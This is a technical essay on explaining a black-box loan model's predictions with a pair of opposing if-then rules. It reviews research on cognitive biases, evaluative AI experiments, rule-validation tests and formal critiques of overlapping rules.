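People neglect base rates too. Kahneman and Tversky described a person drawn at random from a group and asked whether the person was an engineer or a lawyer. Participants relied mostly on the description and paid little attention to how many engineers and lawyers the group contained. Kliegr and colleagues apply this finding to the number of cases behind a rule, but a loan officer could also forget that 40% of all applicants default. The message shows the base rate next to each count as an "average group", so the officer can compare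 14 defaults with 8.

Users can also misread the word "and". In one experiment, participants shaded diagrams to show what they took it to mean, and about a quarter shaded everyone in either category. Someone who reads a rule this way will think that each extra condition makes the group larger. The ambiguity disappears when "and" joins whole statements, which is why the message uses "had a high income and also had no previous default".

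Readers also confuse a rule with its reverse, which can have a very different probability. For example, 70% of the new-in-job renters defaulted, but only 17.5% of the defaulters were new-in-job renters. In one study, about half of the participants mostly gave the reverse probability when asked how likely someone was to belong to a class. To help prevent this, the message names the group first and then counts its outcomes.

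### Which rule comes first, and when to leave one out

Information that comes first has more influence. In an experiment that Kliegr and colleagues describe, 48% of participants said they would buy a product when they saw its description before its price, and 22% when they saw the price first. A lender that always put the confirmatory rule first would therefore give the model's prediction a small advantage in every case.

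Kliegr and colleagues recommend putting the strongest rule first but don't specify how to measure strength. If we used the odds factor, the confirmatory rule would come first for our applicant, and the contradictory rule would come first for the third applicant, who had a clean record but not a high income.

A screen can also show the rules side by side. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, notes that tables make the parts of rules easier to align and compare. A side-by-side layout also reduces the problem of order, although most readers will still start on the left.

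Asking the officer to respond to the rules may help more than rearranging them. In a study of clinical-style judgments, taking notes reduced the effect of order more than training people about the bias did. In another study, instructions to look for evidence on both sides cut the share of people who favoured their own side from 50% to 27.5%. A lender could ask the officer to write one sentence on whether the contradictory rule matters for this applicant, and why.

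Bad news also attracts more attention than good news, so "default" may stand out more than "repay". Kliegr and colleagues suggest replacing negative words with neutral ones, but lenders need the precise meaning of "default". The message therefore keeps the word and gives both outcomes for each group, so that "default" appears with both groups.

Showing a very weak contradictory rule can backfire. In a forensic experiment, people who saw weak evidence of guilt tended to become less convinced that the accused was guilty. An officer who reads a weak argument for default might likewise conclude that no better one exists. A poor option can also make the one beside it look better. When researchers added a clearly inferior microwave oven to a choice of two, the share of people who chose the similar but better one rose from 43% to 60%.

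A workable policy is to leave out any rule whose 95% interval includes the base rate. If the best contradictory rule for an applicant covered ten people, five of whom defaulted, its interval would run from 24% to 76%. That includes the base rate of 40%, so the lender would omit the rule. "J and R" passes this test only before correction for the search, so the lender keeps it in the message and adds the warning about chance.

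The lender should set this policy in advance and apply it to confirmatory rules as well. When it omits a rule, it should state that the search found no clear evidence on that side, or the officer might assume that nobody looked.

### How many conditions to show

Designers of rule learners usually assume that people prefer short rules. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, tested this with 158 pairs of rules, each with a longer and a shorter rule that were about equally general. 258 crowd workers in the United States, Britain and Canada made 1,002 judgments of which rule was more plausible, on a five-point scale from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. In the table, a positive correlation means that people preferred longer rules.

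| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Judgments | Correlation of length with plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

Only the results for cities and mushrooms were statistically significant, and both favoured longer rules. A further experiment suggests that workers preferred longer rules partly because they misread "and". New groups of workers had to answer questions about its meaning before taking part. The share who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for the city rules and from 13% to 44% for the mushroom rules. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. The harder quiz may also have selected more careful workers, so better understanding of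 "and" may not explain the whole change.

These experiments measured which rule people found believable, not whether they understood it or used it well. In an earlier study that did measure performance, people answered questions about larger models more slowly and less accurately. But doctors in a 1993 study rejected a decision tree's rules because they were too short. They preferred a display that gave a weight for every fact and separated the facts that confirmed the diagnosis from those that contradicted it. This is an early sign that experts may welcome evidence on both sides.

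A lender should not add conditions just to make a rule sound convincing, because each condition shrinks the group of cases behind the rule. The third applicant's rules are "C, so repay" and "J, R and no high income, so default", and some officers may find the second more persuasive simply because it is more detailed. The counts, 95 of 130 for the first rule and 11 of 12 for the second, are a better basis for comparison.

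Readers may also assume that every condition in a rule matters equally. Kliegr and colleagues suggest showing how informative each one is. For the contradictory rule, the officer could open a second line that shows each condition on its own: 30 of the 52 people new in their job defaulted, as did 45 of the 85 renters.

Familiar conditions help too. Fürnkranz's *Towards Interpretable Rule Learning* gives examples from a study in which users rated rules about the quality of living in cities. They liked a rule that predicted a low quality of living for African capitals, but not one that combined the number of records made in a city with its average January temperature, although both rules separated the classes well. If two conditions pick out nearly the same borrowers, the lender should use the one its officers recognise.

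Raw if-then rules may not be the best format. In *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025), participants judged explanations of predicted risk for four patient profiles and rated them as more interpretable when the researchers had simplified the rules, for example into a list of factors with percentages. These ratings don't measure whether people make better decisions.

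### Experiments with evidence on both sides

The main argument for showing both sides comes from *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (Miller, 2023). It proposes "evaluative AI", in which a system need not recommend anything. The system helps people rule out unlikely options, then gives evidence for and against any option they want to examine. For example, a doctor might learn that diseases A and C are the most likely, then ask what supports and contradicts each. Miller wants people to rely on the evidence instead of a recommendation, and to keep control of which options they explore.

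Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people recruited online. Each participant used six features, such as age and location, to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The evidence was a positive or negative weight for each feature, equal to the logarithm of an odds factor. *Over-reliance* is how often participants gave the same answer as the model when it was wrong, and *under-reliance* is how often they gave a different answer when it was right. The Brier score measures how far people's stated probabilities were from the truth, so lower is better.

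| What participants saw | Brier score | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence about it | 0.29 | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence, with the prediction hidden | 0.30 | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence about all three prices, with the prediction hidden | 0.27 | 53.3% | 24.4% |

The third display had a significantly better Brier score than the other two and took no longer to use. The second row suggests that over-reliance fell because the prediction was hidden, though Le and colleagues credit evaluative AI. Hiding the prediction reduced over-reliance by about 20 points even when participants saw evidence about only one price. Adding evidence about the other prices hardly changed over-reliance, but it led people to reject far fewer correct predictions.

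The model's accuracy also matters. Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which rewards people for doubting it. Compared with the first display, the third reduced agreement with the model by about 21 percentage points when the model was wrong and by about 7 when it was right. If those rates stayed the same, the third display would cause more errors than it prevented if the model were right more than about 76% of the time.

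Showing users evidence for and against a decision can still mislead them if the evidence is wrong. In a follow-up experiment, the display for one house showed only supporting evidence for a medium price and strong evidence against a high price. Every participant who saw it chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high".

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a less favourable result. 375 participants in Germany used 20 facts about each of four people to estimate the probability that the person earned more than the median income. The cases came from a pool of 20 people, 15 of whom the model classified correctly. Participants saw the evidence for and against, derived from SHAP values, as bar charts and text. One group had to click a button to see each side.

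| Group | Participants | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant, so the experiment is not good evidence that any display helped or harmed accuracy. All three groups with evidence were significantly slower than the two without it. Kornowicz did not measure over-reliance separately. Of those who had to ask for the evidence, 63% opened both sides for every case. A lender should therefore show the contradictory rule by default, because some officers will never click to see it.

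The two experiments do not strictly contradict each other. Le and colleagues had no group without help, and the two experiments used different tasks and models of different accuracy. Kornowicz's experiment could also have missed a modest effect because it had only four cases per person.

Explanations that give only one side have had mixed results as well. Kornowicz cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which recommendations improved performance but explanations added nothing. In another experiment, 45 people received advice about insulin doses from a simulated system that was right two thirds of the time. Those who also saw an if-then rule or a past example followed the advice more often than those who saw no explanation, but neither type of explanation led to significantly more correct decisions. In a companion experiment with 45 other people, rules helped participants identify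 the factor behind the advice but not predict the advice in new cases, even though participants felt they understood the system better.

### Patterns that argue with each other

The research closest to opposed rules is on text classifiers. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2022) presents AXPLR, a method for explaining a model that adds up the weights of the word patterns found in a text. In the paper's example, the model classifies "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant" as positive with a probability of 57%.

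| Pattern in the sentence | Weight towards "positive" |
|---|---|
| A positive word ("better") | +1.2 |
| "Hot sausages" | +0.5 |
| "Nothing" | −0.4 |
| "Nothing" followed by a positive word | −0.9 |

The weights and a constant of −0.1 add up to 0.3, which a standard formula converts into the 57%. A simple list would give "better" as the main reason for the prediction, even though the last pattern largely cancels that word's effect, because the model treats "nothing better" as much less positive than "better". Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni therefore argue that "hot sausages" is the deciding pattern. AXPLR treats each pattern as an argument for one class, and works out which patterns support or attack each other from how specific they are.

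Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni compared how plausible and helpful different explanations were in two experiments with people, using data that included reviews and spam, and report advantages for AXPLR. Each AXPLR pattern resembles a small rule for or against the prediction, but its strength is a weight inside the model, not a count of past cases. The method requires a model that people can already inspect, so it does not explain a black box.

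None of these experiments showed users a confirmatory rule and a contradictory rule together, with counts for each. Le and colleagues and Kornowicz showed users the effects of single features, and the insulin experiments gave one rule at a time. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), a tool that displays positive and negative evidence for skin cancer diagnoses, had not been tested on users when Kornowicz reviewed it. The case for showing both rules therefore depends on related evidence, and a lender that shows both should compare its officers' decisions with and without the second rule.

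The house-price experiment suggests that the lender could also try moving the prediction from the first line of the message to the end, so that officers read both rules and make a provisional decision before they see it. The headings "for repayment" and "for default" do not reveal the prediction, and neither does ordering the rules by odds factor. Officers might then be less likely to accept wrong predictions, but they would probably also reject more correct ones, so this version suits a model that is often wrong better than one that rarely is.

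## Checking the pair and recognising failures

Before a lender shows the two rules to its loan officers, someone must decide whether the system that produces them is good enough. The tester needs recent cases with known outcomes that were not used to train the model or to search for the rules. Five tests find most of the faults.

| Test | What to compute | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Recount | The confidence of both rules on the new cases, with intervals | An interval that includes the base rate |
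| Fidelity, for rules learned from the model's predictions | The share of covered cases in which the prediction matches the head | A share close to the one for all cases |
| Resampling | Both rules again, from many resampled copies of the old data | Different rules that cover different people |
| Availability | How often each kind of rule exists, for correct and for wrong predictions | Confirmatory rules that are as common for wrong predictions as for correct ones |
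| Warning | The model's error rate when the contradictory rule is stronger | An error rate no higher than for other cases |

### The five tests on the loan rules

Suppose the lender has 400 newer loans, which it granted before the model influenced any decisions. Of the borrowers, 232 repaid (58%) and 168 defaulted (42%). All the counts for newer loans in this section are invented.

| Rule | Covered | Outcome matches the head | Confidence | 95% interval | Base rate | Odds factor |
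|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I and C, so repay | 96 | 82 | 85% | 77% to 91% | 58% | 4.2 |
| J and R, so default | 42 | 25 | 60% | 44% to 73% | 42% | 2.0 |

Both rules are weaker than on the original 200 loans, where their odds factors were 6.0 and 3.5. Some decline is normal, because a search favours rules that did well by chance in the old data. The new intervals need no correction for the 15 bodies, since the lender fixed both rules before looking at the new loans. The confirmatory rule passes easily, but the contradictory rule only just passes. If 20 of the 42 loans had defaulted instead of 25, its interval would have run from 33% to 62%, and the lender should have dropped it.

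The officer's message should now give only the new counts, because adding the old counts to them would bring back part of the exaggeration. The tester should also recount the pairs for many other applicants, since two rules reveal little about the whole system.

The fidelity test needs a base rate too. Suppose the model predicts "repay" for 280 of the 400 newer applicants (70%), including 92 of the 96 with a high income and a clean record (96%). It predicts "default" for the other 120 (30%), including 19 of the 42 new-in-job renters (45%). Both rules have a fidelity above the base rate for their prediction. A fidelity of 72% for the confirmatory rule would be a bad result despite seeming high, because the model predicts "repay" for 70% of all applicants.

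For the resampling test, the tester draws 200 applicants at random from the original 200, putting each one back after drawing, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester then runs both searches again on this sample. After a few hundred repetitions, the tester counts how often the searches found each original rule again and how many of the people it covered the new rules also cover.

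Running the search again on unchanged data is not enough to show that the rules are stable. Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024), in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, point out that a method which creates no artificial neighbours gives identical cases identical rules. Such a method passes a rerun automatically. Methods that draw random neighbours should pass both a rerun and a test on changed data. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) uses the Variable Stability Index to compare repeated runs and finds that LIME's stability depends heavily on the type of classifier it explains. LoRMIkA's perfect stability score also came from reruns, so it does not show how new data would affect the rules.

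The contradictory loan rule, "J and R", is more fragile than the confirmatory one. If three of the 14 defaulters it covers had repaid, the base rate of default would have been 38.5%. "J and R" would then have scored (11 + 3.85)/(20 + 10) = 0.495, just below the 0.498 for J alone, and the search would have stopped at J. For the confirmatory rule to change, at least five of its 45 repayers, none of them renters, would have had to default, and even then the search would only have added R.

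The last two tests need a pair of searches for every newer applicant. Suppose the model was right about 316 of the 400 and wrong about 84. A rule qualifies if its interval excludes the base rate.

| | Correct predictions (316) | Wrong predictions (84) |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying confirmatory rule | 304 (96%) | 79 (94%) |
| Qualifying contradictory rule | 104 (33%) | 52 (62%) |
| Contradictory rule stronger, by odds factor | 19 (6%) | 29 (35%) |

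The model was wrong about 21% of all applicants and about 21% of those with a confirmatory rule (79 of 383), so having a confirmatory rule is no evidence that a prediction is right. A stronger contradictory rule is a warning, because the model was wrong in 29 of the 48 cases that had one (60%), compared with 55 of the other 352 (16%). If it had been wrong in only 10 of the 48, which is about its overall error rate, the warning would have been worthless.

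The tester should also look at the 48 predictions to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. If these contain as many errors and mostly concern the same applicants, the contradictory rule may still help an officer understand the risk, but the lender could have found the doubtful cases without it.

### Four failures and their signs

A rule may rest on only a few cases. Besides a low count, the usual sign is an oddly narrow numeric range. In a credit assessment example from Kozielski and colleagues, the model wrongly rated a "bad" customer as "good". The confirmatory rule required an instalment between 75.18 and 76.12. The contradictory rule required a credit amount between 1,804 and 1,843 and an instalment of at most 100.69, and it covered only 2% of the "bad" customers. It is hard to see why borrowing 1,850 instead of 1,840 should change a customer's risk. Requiring wider ranges and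 a minimum coverage prevents most such rules.

Correlated features can also make several rules equally good. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes that even the anchor for a single case is not always unique. If nearly all the lender's new-in-job applicants were also under 25, the search might return "J and R" on one sample and "under 25 and R" on the next. The lender can recognise this problem when resampled rules use different features but cover almost the same people. The counts are still correct, but an officer who sees only "J and R" will not realise that the rule could equally be about age, which the lender may have no right to use. The lender can look for substitutes by listing every other condition that picks out nearly the same group.

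The system may also find a confirmatory rule for almost any prediction, including wrong ones. Before correction for the search, our loan applicant has a qualifying rule for each class, so the officer would have seen a supporting rule whatever the model predicted. In the credit example, both rules had a precision of 100%, although the prediction was wrong. Kozielski and colleagues report a similar case from leukaemia diagnosis, in which the model wrongly predicted genetic aberrations. The confirmatory rule had no exceptions, while the contradictory rule, which gave the right answer, was correct for 13 of the 15 patients it covered, so a doctor who trusted the more precise rule would have accepted the error.

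Comparing correct and wrong predictions, as in the availability test, reveals this failure. A stricter check is to replace the model's predictions with random classes and run the system again. If it finds confirmatory rules almost as often, their existence is not evidence about the model.

Finally, a rule can be plausible without showing which features the model uses. Kozielski and colleagues say an ideal set of explanatory rules makes the same decisions as the model, uses the same features, and ranks those features in the same order. They tested these three conditions on 30 datasets. They measured agreement on decisions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. To compare features, they divided the number found in both the rule and the model's list of most important features by the number found in either.

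Kappa was 0.83 on test data with random forests as black boxes, one rule for each training example and the model's predictions as labels. The feature overlap averaged only 0.18, so the rules mostly matched the model's decisions using different features. Rules learned from the original labels had a kappa of 0.84, so good agreement with the model did not depend on learning from its predictions.

To fix this, they give the search the model's feature ranking, calculated with SHAP for each case. The search starts with only the most important feature and adds the others in order of importance. This raised the average overlap from 0.18 to 0.69 for random forests and from 0.24 to 0.76 for boosted trees, but slightly reduced agreement on decisions. In a separate comparison on 21 datasets, Anchors reached 0.42 and 0.34, and the new method reached 0.76 and 0.78.

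The improvement is partly built in, because the search uses the same ranking as the test that evaluates it. SHAP also only approximates what a model does. A tester can get more direct evidence by replacing each covered applicant's values for the rule's features with someone else's and running the model again. If the predictions rarely change, the model does not depend much on those features.

The last two failures matter most when the rules are learned from true outcomes. If they were learned from the predictions of a model that guessed at random, there would be no real pattern to learn, and fidelity on new cases would fall to the base rate. Rules learned from true outcomes look just as strong and sensible however bad the model is, and they pass the recount because it checks them against true outcomes rather than the model's predictions. Only tests that use the model's errors or change its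 inputs can reveal the problem.

### Rules that conflict between neighbours

Two similar applicants can receive local explanations that each cover both applicants but predict different classes. Bobek and Mozolewski say such conflicts arise because local methods fit a rule to one neighbourhood but display it without the neighbourhood's limits, so readers apply it to everybody. Their measure of disagreement, CC-EDU, works as follows for one case.

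1. Find the case's *k* nearest neighbours and take the rule that explains each of them.
2. Compare the case's own rule with each of these. Two rules conflict if they predict different classes and, of the neighbours that either rule covers, both cover at least 1%.
3. Multiply that share by 0.5 + 0.3 × (the overlap in features) + 0.2 × (a term for the rules' confidence).
4. Add up the results for all the conflicts and divide by *k*.

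The two loan rules share no features. If all 200 applicants form the neighbourhood, the overlap of 6/64 gives a disagreement of 0.047 to 0.066 in step 3, depending on the confidence term.

Bobek and Mozolewski computed CC-EDU for rules from LUX in 1,350 combinations of dataset and settings, with neighbourhoods of 5 to 100 cases. Their repair, which adds a condition to one of the conflicting rules, reduced the score by between 5.7% on sonar data and 13.5% on iris flowers. On German credit data, the score fell from 0.0250 to 0.0226. They report that fidelity hardly changed, but they measured it against the true classes rather than the model's predictions, so their figures show only that the repaired rules were about as accurate as before.

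The repair worked far better on a classifier that used sensor data to recognise what a coal-mine cutting machine was doing. Bobek and Mozolewski added expert-written rules and allowed the program to change only the learned rules. The disagreement fell by 69%, and the F1 score of the rules rose by 15%. A lender could likewise add its written credit policy as rules that the program cannot change.

Narrowing a rule can raise the score, although Bobek and Mozolewski state that it never can. Adding R to "I and C" leaves the same six people in the overlap but cuts the number covered by either rule from 64 to 35, so the overlap rises from 9% to 17% of the people covered. Their repair would not add R, because all six people rent, but a condition that removed one of the six and many people outside the overlap could have the same effect. They did not test how much the results depend on the 1% threshold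 or the weights.

A high score is useful to a lender that shows both rules because it identifies applicants in regions where the classes mix. The repair is less useful because it narrows the rules that would have revealed the mixing.

### Explaining 700 models instead of one

Equally accurate models can make the same prediction for different reasons, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. A rule method that explains one model well may therefore fail on another. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *CFIRE* by training 50 similarly accurate neural networks on each of 14 datasets.

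CFIRE builds its rules for one predicted class at a time.

1. A local explainer such as LIME marks the features that mattered for each case in the class.
2. The program finds sets of features that often matter together.
3. For each set, it draws the smallest box, a range for every feature, around the relevant cases. If the box lets in too many cases from other classes, a decision tree splits it.
4. It keeps adding the box that covers the most remaining cases until the class is covered.

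A rule set counts as a failure if it is no better than chance or has no rule for at least one class. CFIRE failed for 13 of the 700 networks. Anchors failed for 564 when limited to the same number of rules, and for 65 with no limit. CFIRE's F1 scores also varied little among the 50 networks for each dataset, with a standard deviation of at most 0.05 in most cases.

Rules can change even when their scores stay the same. For one network that predicts whether people give blood, Müller and colleagues show the rules that CFIRE built from two local explainers, LIME and Integrated Gradients. Both sets had an F1 score of about 0.90. In the LIME set, the time since the last donation appears only in the rule for donors, while in the Integrated Gradients set it appears only in the rule for non-donors. Users who saw different sets would draw opposite conclusions about which class that feature helps to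 identify.

Because CFIRE treats each class separately, its rules for different classes can cover the same case. *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* defines ambiguity as the share of cases where this happens. On HELOC, a credit dataset, average ambiguity was 79% with KernelSHAP as the local explainer, 30% with LIME and 29% with Integrated Gradients, using the same applicants and networks each time. A lender using CFIRE would thus find opposed rules for about three in ten applicants or about eight in ten, depending on a technical choice that loan officers would not see. The availability test should therefore cover every explainer the lender might use.

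The 2026 pruning method counts how often each rule decides a prediction, then removes the rules that do so least often, as long as accuracy on the data used to build the rules falls by less than 5%.

| Local explainer | Change in number of rules | Change in ambiguity | Change in F1 on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | −45% | −47% | −0.04% |
| LIME | −37% | −32% | −0.06% |
| Integrated Gradients | −31% | −32% | −0.09% |

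Pruning hardly reduced accuracy, so many of the conflicts came from rules the set did not need. On the autouniv dataset, however, 30% to 50% of cases stayed ambiguous. The networks were right only 41% of the time on that dataset, so its classes were probably hard to separate by any method. A contradictory rule that survives pruning is more likely to reflect a real overlap between classes, though pruning can also remove a good rule that always comes second to a better one.

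### The formal critique

Researchers who study explanations with logic consider it a defect when two rules with different heads cover the same case. In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) object that a set of such rules is not a classifier, because it gives some cases two answers. They add that checking only recorded cases for overlap is not enough, since an unrecorded case may still satisfy both rules.

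They also accept only "why" explanations, whose features are *sufficient* to guarantee the prediction and *minimal*, meaning that none can be dropped without losing that guarantee. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) determine when a person can read such an explanation directly from a rule set. They prove two results for rules whose conditions fix features at exact values.

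- If a rule covers the case and no rule for another class overlaps with it, its features are sufficient.
- If, in addition, no rules for different classes overlap anywhere in the set and the rule has no redundant condition, its features are also minimal.

A condition is redundant if the rule set would behave the same without it, and Siala and colleagues show that this can happen in only two ways. In their example, only people aged 18 or over have a salary, so the condition "age above 10" adds nothing to a rule that requires a salary. They call this *local* redundancy. The same rule also requires that size is not 140, but another rule gives the same class to everyone who has a salary and a size of 140. Dropping the size condition would therefore change nothing, so it is *globally* redundant.

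To detect overlap, a program checks whether any possible case could satisfy both bodies. Siala and colleagues ran this check on rule sets from two public toolkits. In sets from Orange, on average about 50% of the pairs of rules with different heads overlapped, compared with 99% in sets from Boomer, which deliberately combines many overlapping rules to gain accuracy. Decision trees have no overlap, but many of their conditions are redundant. Among 196 classification trees from scikit-learn, 175 had at least one globally redundant condition, and in those trees about a third of all conditions were globally redundant.

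Siala and colleagues then applied the check to anchors for different cases. On data from Lending Club, a loan website, they found conflicts for all four types of model.

| Model | Accuracy on test data | Anchors | Conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 82.5% | 159 | 1.1% |
| Random forest | 83.6% | 278 | 1.2% |
| Boosted trees | 82.9% | 260 | 2.5% |
| Logistic regression | 83.5% | 50 | 9.4% |

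They suggest that anchors conflict less when the model predicts better. The loan figures do little to support this, because logistic regression was almost as accurate on test data as the random forest but had eight times the rate of conflict. The check also counts combinations of values that may never occur together. It rules out contradictions within one feature, such as a length of 17 that is also above 30, but not a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job. Bobek and Mozolewski avoid this by counting only recorded cases, but they therefore miss conflicts that could appear with the next applicant.

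### Does the critique apply to a deliberate pair?

The lender never uses the contradictory rule to make a prediction. The black box has already predicted "repay", and "J and R, so default" means only that 14 of 20 borrowers who match J and R defaulted. The rules don't choose the class, so no tie-breaker is needed.

This reply fully answers the objection that overlapping rules do not define a classifier. It also explains why the rules must overlap, since both have to cover the applicant. But the reply works only if users see the counts. An officer who reads just "J and R, so default" next to "I and C, so repay" sees two predictions that cannot both be right. Kozielski and colleagues had this problem with their credit customer and found that the contradictory rule "makes explanations difficult to interpret". Both rules had a precision of 100%, so readers could not use precision to choose between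 them.

Despite the reply, the confirmatory rule is not an explanation in the strict sense, because a high income and a clean record are not sufficient for "repay". In the original data, the model predicted "default" for 2 of the 50 people with both features, and adding a contradictory rule does not change that. Marques-Silva and his co-authors are right that a user who needs a guarantee about the model should use a method that provides one.

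Redundant conditions are a fault even in a rule presented as evidence. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) accepts that a redundant explanation is not incorrect, but points out that people can take in only a few conditions at once. It reports tree paths in which up to 60% of the features were redundant. The greedy search mostly avoids this problem because a condition that the others already imply excludes nobody, so it cannot raise the score and the search will not add it. A later condition can make an earlier one unnecessary, but the lender will remove the earlier one by preferring the shorter rule when a deletion leaves the score unchanged. Global redundancy requires two rules for the same class, so it cannot arise in a pair with one rule for each class.
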